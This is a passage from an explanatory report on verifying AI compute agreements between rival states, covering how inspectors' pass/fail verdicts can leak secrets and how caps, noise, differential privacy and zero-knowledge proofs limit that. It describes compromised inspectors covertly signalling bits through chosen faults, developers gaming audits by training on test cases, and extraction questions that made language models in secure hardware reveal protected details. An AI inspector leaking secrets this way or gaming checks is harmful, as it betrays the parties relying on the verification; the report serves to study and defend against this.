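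Limiting the number of verdicts restrains both types of inspector, provided that the verdicts allowed can carry less information than the secret contains. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes an AI assistant that keeps private material on the user's side, consults a cloud service, and records how much its answers could disclose. One of the caps it tests allows about 23 bits. A random six-digit code has only 20, so the cap gives such a code no guaranteed protection. The code did not leak in any of the 48 trials of each type of question, but the paper treats this as an observation, not a guarantee.

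Rowstron's claim that a budget of about 40 questions keeps a 256-bit key safe is also true of one session. At one bit per question, an honest auditor that will answer questions about the key reveals all of it in seven sessions. The company has to track the total number of questions itself, since the auditor retains no memory between sessions. A limit low enough to protect the key might also interfere with the audit, since seven of the 21 audits with the correct paper used more than 40 questions.

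### A draft system for rival states

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to deal with compromised inspectors. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. Cankaya assumes that the developer and the recipient are rival states, each with some of the world's best hackers, and that neither trusts a chip made by the other. The system does not exist yet, and Cankaya invites corrections to the draft.

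Devices attached to the data centre's network cables compute a *hash* of all the traffic, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the data. Only the hashes go to the recipient. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes these devices and a gateway that removes other ways of sending a signal, such as variations in timing. The two sides use a coin-flip protocol to jointly generate any random numbers the devices need. The developer recomputes every hash to check that nothing else has gone out with it. The devices don't attach the time, because its last digits could conceal a message.

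Later, the recipient can challenge some of the hashes. The developer has to feed the data behind them into an evaluation environment that is inside its own data centre but cut off from outside networks. The environment contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. They check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and screen it for violations, possibly with an AI inspector similar to Rowstron's.

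The recipient, then, may mainly choose the sample. A hash doesn't show what kind of data it was computed from, so in the simplest version the recipient can only select stretches of traffic more or less blindly. The developer can add labels, such as "reply to a user's request", that let the recipient choose more precisely. The recipient can also propose new screening software, even for old data, because the system keeps the evidence and can run arbitrary programs on it. Cankaya suggests that a simple, secure device could check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. That check would let the developer veto a program, but not the recipient's choice of data to run it on.

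If the computers find no violation, only the hashes that the recipient had challenged, and therefore already knew, leave the environment. If they find one, the release could point to the hashes of the suspicious data, which would reveal more than a plain "fail". Flagging individual hashes effectively gives a separate verdict on each item in the sample, so a challenge to 3,000 items can reveal up to 3,000 bits.

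Samples of that size are realistic. According to the draft, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation that affects 0.1 per cent of the traffic. If every item passes, as a compliant developer would expect, the recipient learns little beyond the developer's compliance. The danger comes from combining a broad rule with informative labels. If a program flagged any reply about chemistry, its verdicts on thousands of user requests would give the recipient a good picture of what the developer's customers are working on.

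To defend against a compromised inspector, the three sets of computers compare their results before anything leaves. If the recipient's machine substitutes a secret for the true verdict, its result won't match the other two and nothing goes out. But the recipient can see that nothing went out, so a malicious machine can send one bit by choosing whether to produce a wrong result, with a missing release meaning 1 and a normal one meaning 0. Cankaya takes this point from Yen and Joye (2000). *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* showed that an attacker who causes a temporary fault in a smart card can learn bits of its secret key just from whether the card then gives a correct answer, even if the card checks its results before sending them.

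Genuine faults will also happen, so the two sides cannot treat every missing release as an attack. The draft proposes that they agree on a tolerable rate of faults and investigate when faults exceed it. It leaves open what that rate should be and whether any leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable. In a footnote, Cankaya warns that even "single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential", because the recipient's machines in the environment work directly on weights, training data and customers' data.

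Setting the budget is harder than counting one bit per fault, because the choice of which challenges fail also carries information. Suppose the agreement allows three faults in 1,000 challenges. A malicious machine that keeps a record of earlier challenges can select which ones to spoil, and there are about 167 million ways to select up to three. The pattern can therefore carry 27 bits, enough to reveal the training compute to within 5 per cent and the name of one supplier out of 10,000. If the operators wiped the machine's memory after every challenge, it could no longer spread a message over several challenges, but each fault could still reveal something about the data being checked.

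Keeping the recipient's machines away from the data also avoids the problem. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, which proposes a similar system of random challenges, lists three arrangements for the recomputation. The developer could do it inside an enclosure that the recipient controls, the recipient could do it inside one that the developer controls, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof. With a proof, no inspector sees the secrets, so there is nobody to compromise. Cankaya keeps proofs as a fallback because they take a lot of computation. In one system cited in the draft, a single processor took over 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

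### Where the comparison misleads

Someone could reasonably object that label attacks make inspections look far more dangerous than they are. The attackers in the laboratory chose their own inputs, got up to 100 billion answers, and had nobody watching them. An inspection might involve 40 written questions, and the developer could refuse any of them. Most verdicts would be passes that everyone expected. A membership attacker can hide its activity by opening several accounts, but a rival state that asked about seven oddly precise compute limits in a row would look suspicious. Even one detected attack would hurt a state that wants to appear cooperative, and Cankaya relies on this kind of deterrence throughout.

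The opposite objection is that the attacks understate the risk of inspections. An inspector who can open the files is not limited by membership inference's poor performance on large language models or by the billions of queries that extraction takes. The experiments also targeted only two kinds of secret. No label attack has recovered a supplier's name or the reason a training run was cheap, because a classifier's labels hardly depend on such facts, but someone could ask an inspector about them.

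The first objection seems right about the weights, which are too large for even a compromised inspector to send out in verdicts. The extraction experiments add nothing to that conclusion. The second objection is more convincing for most of the other secrets. One verdict can confirm a record, seven can locate the training compute and 42 can identify three suppliers, and all of these would fit into an inspection about as long as the longest of Rowstron's audits. The poor results of membership attacks on language models are therefore no reassurance to a developer if the inspector will answer questions about the data itself. The fairness audits are a better guide because their examiner also held the secret and answered questions about it directly.

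The developer's consent makes up for this only to the extent that the developer can recognise a harmful question. A binary search on training compute is easy to spot, but a list of 125 random groups of suppliers is harder to recognise as harmful because it looks like an ordinary plan for sampling the data. If the inspector is compromised, the developer could approve every question and still lose the secret.

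## Restrictions on verdicts and how well they work

A developer that cannot spot every harmful question can ask for general rules about what the recipient may ask and how the inspector may answer. Each rule takes away something the attacks need, such as the freedom to choose each question based on earlier answers. Most of the rules also make it harder to catch a developer that cheats.

### Restricting the questions

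One rule requires the recipient to fix its whole list of questions before the inspection starts, which prevents adaptive queries. A rival must then test 127 limits instead of seven to locate a run's training compute, but the rule does much less to protect a list of suppliers.

A developer that sees a fixed list of test cases early can prepare its model for them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that saves money by refusing claims but has to prove to an auditor that its model is accurate. The insurer trains the model on the auditor's own test cases with their correct answers, and adds slightly altered copies of each case labelled "refuse". A decision tree trained on this data gets every test case right and refuses almost everybody else. In one experiment, a model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data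 and under 30 per cent on fresh data from the same source. Six of the nine published auditing schemes the researchers reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

The recipient can prevent this by keeping its list sealed until the developer has *committed* to a model. To commit, the developer publishes a short code computed from the weights, and it cannot later find different weights that produce the same code. Luck and colleagues also recommend fresh test data for every audit. This reduces the developer's confidentiality somewhat, because a fresh test might reveal something new about the model, while repeating an old test on the same model would not.

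Drawing questions at random from an agreed pool provides fresh tests and stops the rival from choosing them. Testing against seven random limits would typically leave the rival with a range whose top is nearly three times its bottom. But random checks are bad at finding rare violations. A sample of 3,000 items has only a 0.3 per cent chance of including a violation that affects one item in a million. Random checks would also prevent an inspector from following up a tip about a particular folder. The developer has to check the pool, since a rival that writes the pool can fill it with the questions it wants answered.

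An agreement can instead fix the limits. If the inspector compares training compute only with powers of ten, the rival can learn only that a run of 4 × 10^25 operations lies between 10^25 and 10^26, however many questions it asks. With m permitted limits, there are only m + 1 possible findings, regardless of the order of the questions. However, the parties cannot tighten the limit gradually as technology changes.

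Questions about the contents of a dataset have no such scale, but the inspector could refuse any that are too narrow. Diffix, a commercial system for querying databases of personal records, rejects questions that match only a few people. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes a known way round such rules, which is to ask about two large groups that differ by one person and compare the answers. A rival could do the same with suppliers. If the data fails a check for text from 5,000 suppliers but passes when the rival leaves one supplier out of the check, that supplier is a source.

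The inspector could block this trick by refusing questions that closely resemble earlier ones. Operators of image classifiers have tried this against attackers who send many slightly altered copies of an image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such defence, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a modified boundary attack later got past Blacklight, and warns that honest users also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera.

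Hooda and colleagues proved that the maximum share of attack queries such a defence can catch falls as it refuses fewer legitimate queries and as the attacker spaces its queries further apart. In their tests on up to a million images, catching more attack queries always meant refusing more legitimate ones.

In an inspection, a ban on near-duplicate questions would stop a fine-grained search for the training compute, but it would also stop an honest recheck under a slightly lower limit. It would probably miss the random groups of suppliers, because two groups of 2,500 share only about 625 names. The ban would also require a record of past questions, which a stateless AI inspector cannot keep.

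For each rule, the table shows how closely a rival can estimate the run's total of 4 × 10^25 operations from up to seven verdicts, if it starts out knowing only that the total is between 10^25 and 10^27.

| Rule | Top of remaining range divided by bottom | Main cost to the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.04 | none |
| All limits fixed in advance | 1.8 | No follow-up questions |
| No limit within a factor of two of an earlier one | 2 | Refuses some honest rechecks |
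| Limits drawn at random | about 2.8 | May never test the limit that matters |
| Only powers of ten | 10 | Cannot enforce limits in between |

### Restricting the answers

A cap on the number of verdicts is the best-supported restriction, because the counting bound applies to every secret, even when inspectors are compromised. But a cap high enough for a useful inspection does not protect small secrets. In an attack on Diffix, Gadotti and colleagues inferred a private attribute with 91.7 per cent accuracy using at most 32 queries per person, although this version covered only 55.4 per cent of the people in the data. They conclude that limiting the number of queries would not have stopped the attack. Diffix returns noisy counts, which can each carry more than one bit, so 32 verdicts would reveal less.

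The inspector could also combine many results into a single verdict. If it runs 40 tests and reports only whether the developer passed them all, the recipient gets at most one bit instead of 40. The recipient then cannot tell whether a fail means one misplaced file or a forbidden model. The combined verdict is also more likely to be wrong about honest developers. If each test wrongly fails them 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the combined verdict will wrongly fail 33 per cent of them. The inspector can at least tell the developer privately which test it failed. A combined verdict also needs a ban on editing the list of tests, or the rival could learn individual results by replacing one test at a time.

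A less drastic rule is to report every result until the first fail and then stop. In a series of up to 200 questions, the first fail can come at any question or not at all, so there are 201 possible outcomes, which carry at most 7.7 bits, compared with 200 for separate verdicts. Stopping at the third fail instead raises the maximum to 20.3 bits. Like the Ladder, this rule releases little information as long as nothing important happens. It suits a developer that expects to pass, but 7.7 bits are enough to locate the training compute to within 4 per cent. The rival can do this by lowering the limit in up to 127 small steps until the developer fails.

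### Noisy verdicts

Suppose the inspector flips each verdict at random with a probability of 10 per cent. If a pass and a fail were equally likely beforehand, the noisy verdict carries 1 − H(0.1) bits of information on average, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measures the uncertainty that the flips add. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so 0.53 bits remain. The noise does less against a rival that wants to guess a secret. An exact verdict can double the rival's chance of guessing correctly, and a noisy one can still multiply it by 1.8.

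Repetition removes the noise. If the inspector answers the same question nine times and flips each answer independently, the rival can go with the majority. This misleads the rival only when at least five of the nine answers are flipped, which has a probability of

Σ C(9, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(9−i), for i from 5 to 9,

or about 0.1 per cent. By asking each of the seven questions in the compute search nine times, a rival would get the right result more than 99 per cent of the time with 63 verdicts.

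The noise harms the inspection much more, because one honest developer in ten fails and one rule-breaker in ten passes. If only 1 per cent of developers break the rules, 1,000 inspections will produce on average nine correct fails and 99 false ones, so only 8 per cent of fails are correct. A developer that fails wrongly will demand another inspection, and each repeat removes some of the noise that was meant to protect the developer.

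Adding noise to the measurement instead of the verdict makes such errors rarer. For example, the inspector could multiply the measured compute by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.25 before comparing it with a limit of 10^26 operations. A run of 4 × 10^25 operations would then always pass, and only developers close to the limit would risk a false result.

### Reusing the first answer

An inspector can stop a rival from averaging away the noise by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it whenever the same question is asked again. Diffix achieves a similar effect without storing answers. It computes part of its noise from the wording of each condition in a question, so the same wording always gets the same noise. Gadotti and colleagues obtained new noise by asking logically equivalent questions in different words. Diffix computes the rest of its noise from the set of people who match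 the question, so the noise gave the attackers further clues about who was in that set. On four real datasets, their main attack inferred private attributes with 93.3 to 97.1 per cent accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person.

An AI inspector could probably recognise that "Did the run use more than 10^26 operations?" and "Did the run stay within 10^26 operations?" are the same question. But a question about a limit of 1.0001 × 10^26 is different, even though its true answer is almost certainly the same, so the rival could ask nine such variations and get nine independently noisy answers.

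The inspector can prevent this by drawing one random factor for the run's compute, storing it and using it for every limit. The rival can then find only the noisy total, which is within 25 per cent of the true one, however it words its questions. This protects a single quantity, but if the inspector also answers questions about the number of parameters and training tokens, with separate noise for each, the rival can multiply the two noisy values to get another estimate of the compute.

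### The sparse vector technique

Differential privacy gives a provable way to choose how much noise to add. The parties agree on a total ε, often called the privacy budget, and every noisy answer about the same data normally uses up part of it. With the simplest method, each of 200 answers needs 200 times as much noise as a single answer would. The *sparse vector technique* avoids this increase when nearly all the answers are the expected ones.

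Suppose an agreement allows a developer to train on at most 500 documents about any one of 200 dangerous topics. Following the outline in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020), the inspector would proceed as follows:

1. It adds random noise to the limit of 500 and keeps the result secret.
2. For each topic, it counts the documents and adds fresh noise to the count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy limit, it reports "pass" and moves on to the next topic.
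4. The first time a noisy count reaches the noisy limit, it reports "fail" and stops.

All the passes together use no more of the budget than one pass. Adding a document to the data raises each count by at most one, so every pass would still be a pass if the noisy limit were also one higher. In the standard version, the noise on the limit has an average size of 2/ε, so a shift of one changes the probability of any value by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). This one shift covers all the passes, whether there are 20 or 20,000. The fail uses more of the budget, because its noisy count may have to rise by up to two to reach the higher limit. The noise on the counts has an average size of 4/ε, so this rise adds another factor of at most e^(ε/2), for a total of at most e^ε.

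With ε = 1, the inspector has at least a 95 per cent chance of giving the right verdict on every topic whose count is at least 72 documents from the limit. For 2,000 topics, the margin rises only to 90 documents. If the inspector instead added enough noise to release every count separately, the simplest method would need margins of about 1,700 documents in the first case and 21,000 in the second. *A program logic for union bounds* (2016) shows that, in general, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of questions under the sparse vector technique, and in direct proportion to the number of questions under the simpler method.

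To continue after a fail, the inspector has to start again with new noise and use more of the budget, so the technique suits inspections that a developer mostly passes. According to *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026), the recipient may choose its questions and limits adaptively, but one record must have only a bounded effect on any count, and there must be few positive answers, which here means fails.

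Under these conditions, an inspector can find violations that involve many documents but can't detect a lone forbidden file. With the noise in this example and a limit of 72, the inspector could reliably tell a dataset with no weapons texts from one with 144, but not from one with ten. A hostile recipient could also end the inspection early by asking a question that the developer is bound to fail, such as whether fewer than 500 of its documents are in English. The parties would therefore have to agree on the limits beforehand.

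### Secrets larger than one record

Like private training, the sparse vector technique hides whether any one document is in the data, but not facts about the whole dataset. A publisher's million documents can change a count by a million, and the noise in the example averages four, which is too little to hide them. The inspector could hide them by treating each publisher as a single record, but it would then need a million times as much noise and could reliably detect only violations that exceeded the limit by about 72 million documents or more.

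The protection weakens even for a single document if the data contains several copies of it, because the factor e^ε applies once for each copy. Luck and colleagues point out that a developer can duplicate chosen records to weaken their privacy and still pass an audit of its private training, because every training step follows the rules.

Differential privacy does not protect a training method. Its definition compares what one procedure does with two slightly different datasets. The procedure is the same in both cases, so the definition does not limit what a rival can learn about it. A developer could publish its entire training code and still satisfy the definition, as long as the code revealed nothing about the data.

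Randomly flipping verdicts protects secrets of every kind, but the protection weakens with each additional verdict. With a 10 per cent chance of a flip, no verdict is more than nine times as likely under one possible secret as under another, so each verdict has an ε of ln 9, or about 2.2. These values add up, so ten verdicts have a total ε of about 22, which is no protection in practice. For secrets about a whole company, noise therefore delays a patient rival but doesn't usefully limit what it can eventually learn.

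### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof about a committed model hides everything except the verdict and removes the risk of a compromised inspector, but it does not reduce what the verdict reveals. A rival with proofs for seven well-chosen compute limits could estimate the total compute as precisely as it could from an inspector's verdicts on the same limits.

The system in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both points. The developer commits to a language model. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them without revealing any weights. The auditor accepts the model if its *loss*, a measure of prediction error, falls within an agreed range. One suggested use is a membership check, in which the auditor submits a single text and treats a low loss as a sign that the model has memorised it. The cryptography can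 thus work perfectly while the auditor carries out a membership attack. The public statement also includes the proved loss, so the auditor gets a score, which reveals more than pass or fail.

Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 512-token test would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data, and did not run the whole protocol on a trained model. The proof also does not show how the developer trained the model, so it could not verify a limit on training compute.

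Proving facts about training is much harder. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a design for verifying the training of leading models while keeping their architecture secret. The paper argues that such a system could work but does not demonstrate one. It estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and lists thirteen open problems.

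Some inspections also depend on human judgement, such as whether a chemistry text would help someone build a weapon. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that no general zero-knowledge method exists for checks that rely on an outside source, such as an expert or a laboratory. They construct a case in which the secret must pass a series of tests with random-looking results. To catch false claims, the recipient must look up some of the results itself, and each request has to name the secret.

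They also prove that the problem disappears if the outside source signs its answers. An expert could read each text and sign a judgement, and the developer could then prove that every text had a valid signature declaring it harmless. The recipient would not see the texts, but the developer would again have to trust a person, the expert, with its secrets.

### Trusted model environments

An AI inspector in secure hardware could make such judgements without an outside expert. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a working version of the idea Shumailov and colleagues had proposed. They ran language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters inside such hardware. Other parties could ask questions about a private document or database, and the data's owner listed the details that had to stay secret.

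The hardware did not stop the model from revealing those details in its answers. When the researchers wrote questions designed to extract them, 49 to 100 per cent of the answers revealed something on the list. They trained the model to resist such questions and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary. Leakage fell to 5 per cent or less on average. The check took 8.6 seconds per answer, and a rewrite took another 29.4 seconds. The model always generated the same number of tokens so that response times would not reveal the length of an answer.

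These results come from experiments and do not prove that better questions would fail. Duddu and He tested mostly free-text answers and did not consider attacks on the hardware itself. An inspector that can only answer "pass" or "fail" could not print a secret name, so it would not need most of these filters. But the filters, like the one in Rowstron's prototype, could still let through a one-word verdict that gives a secret away.
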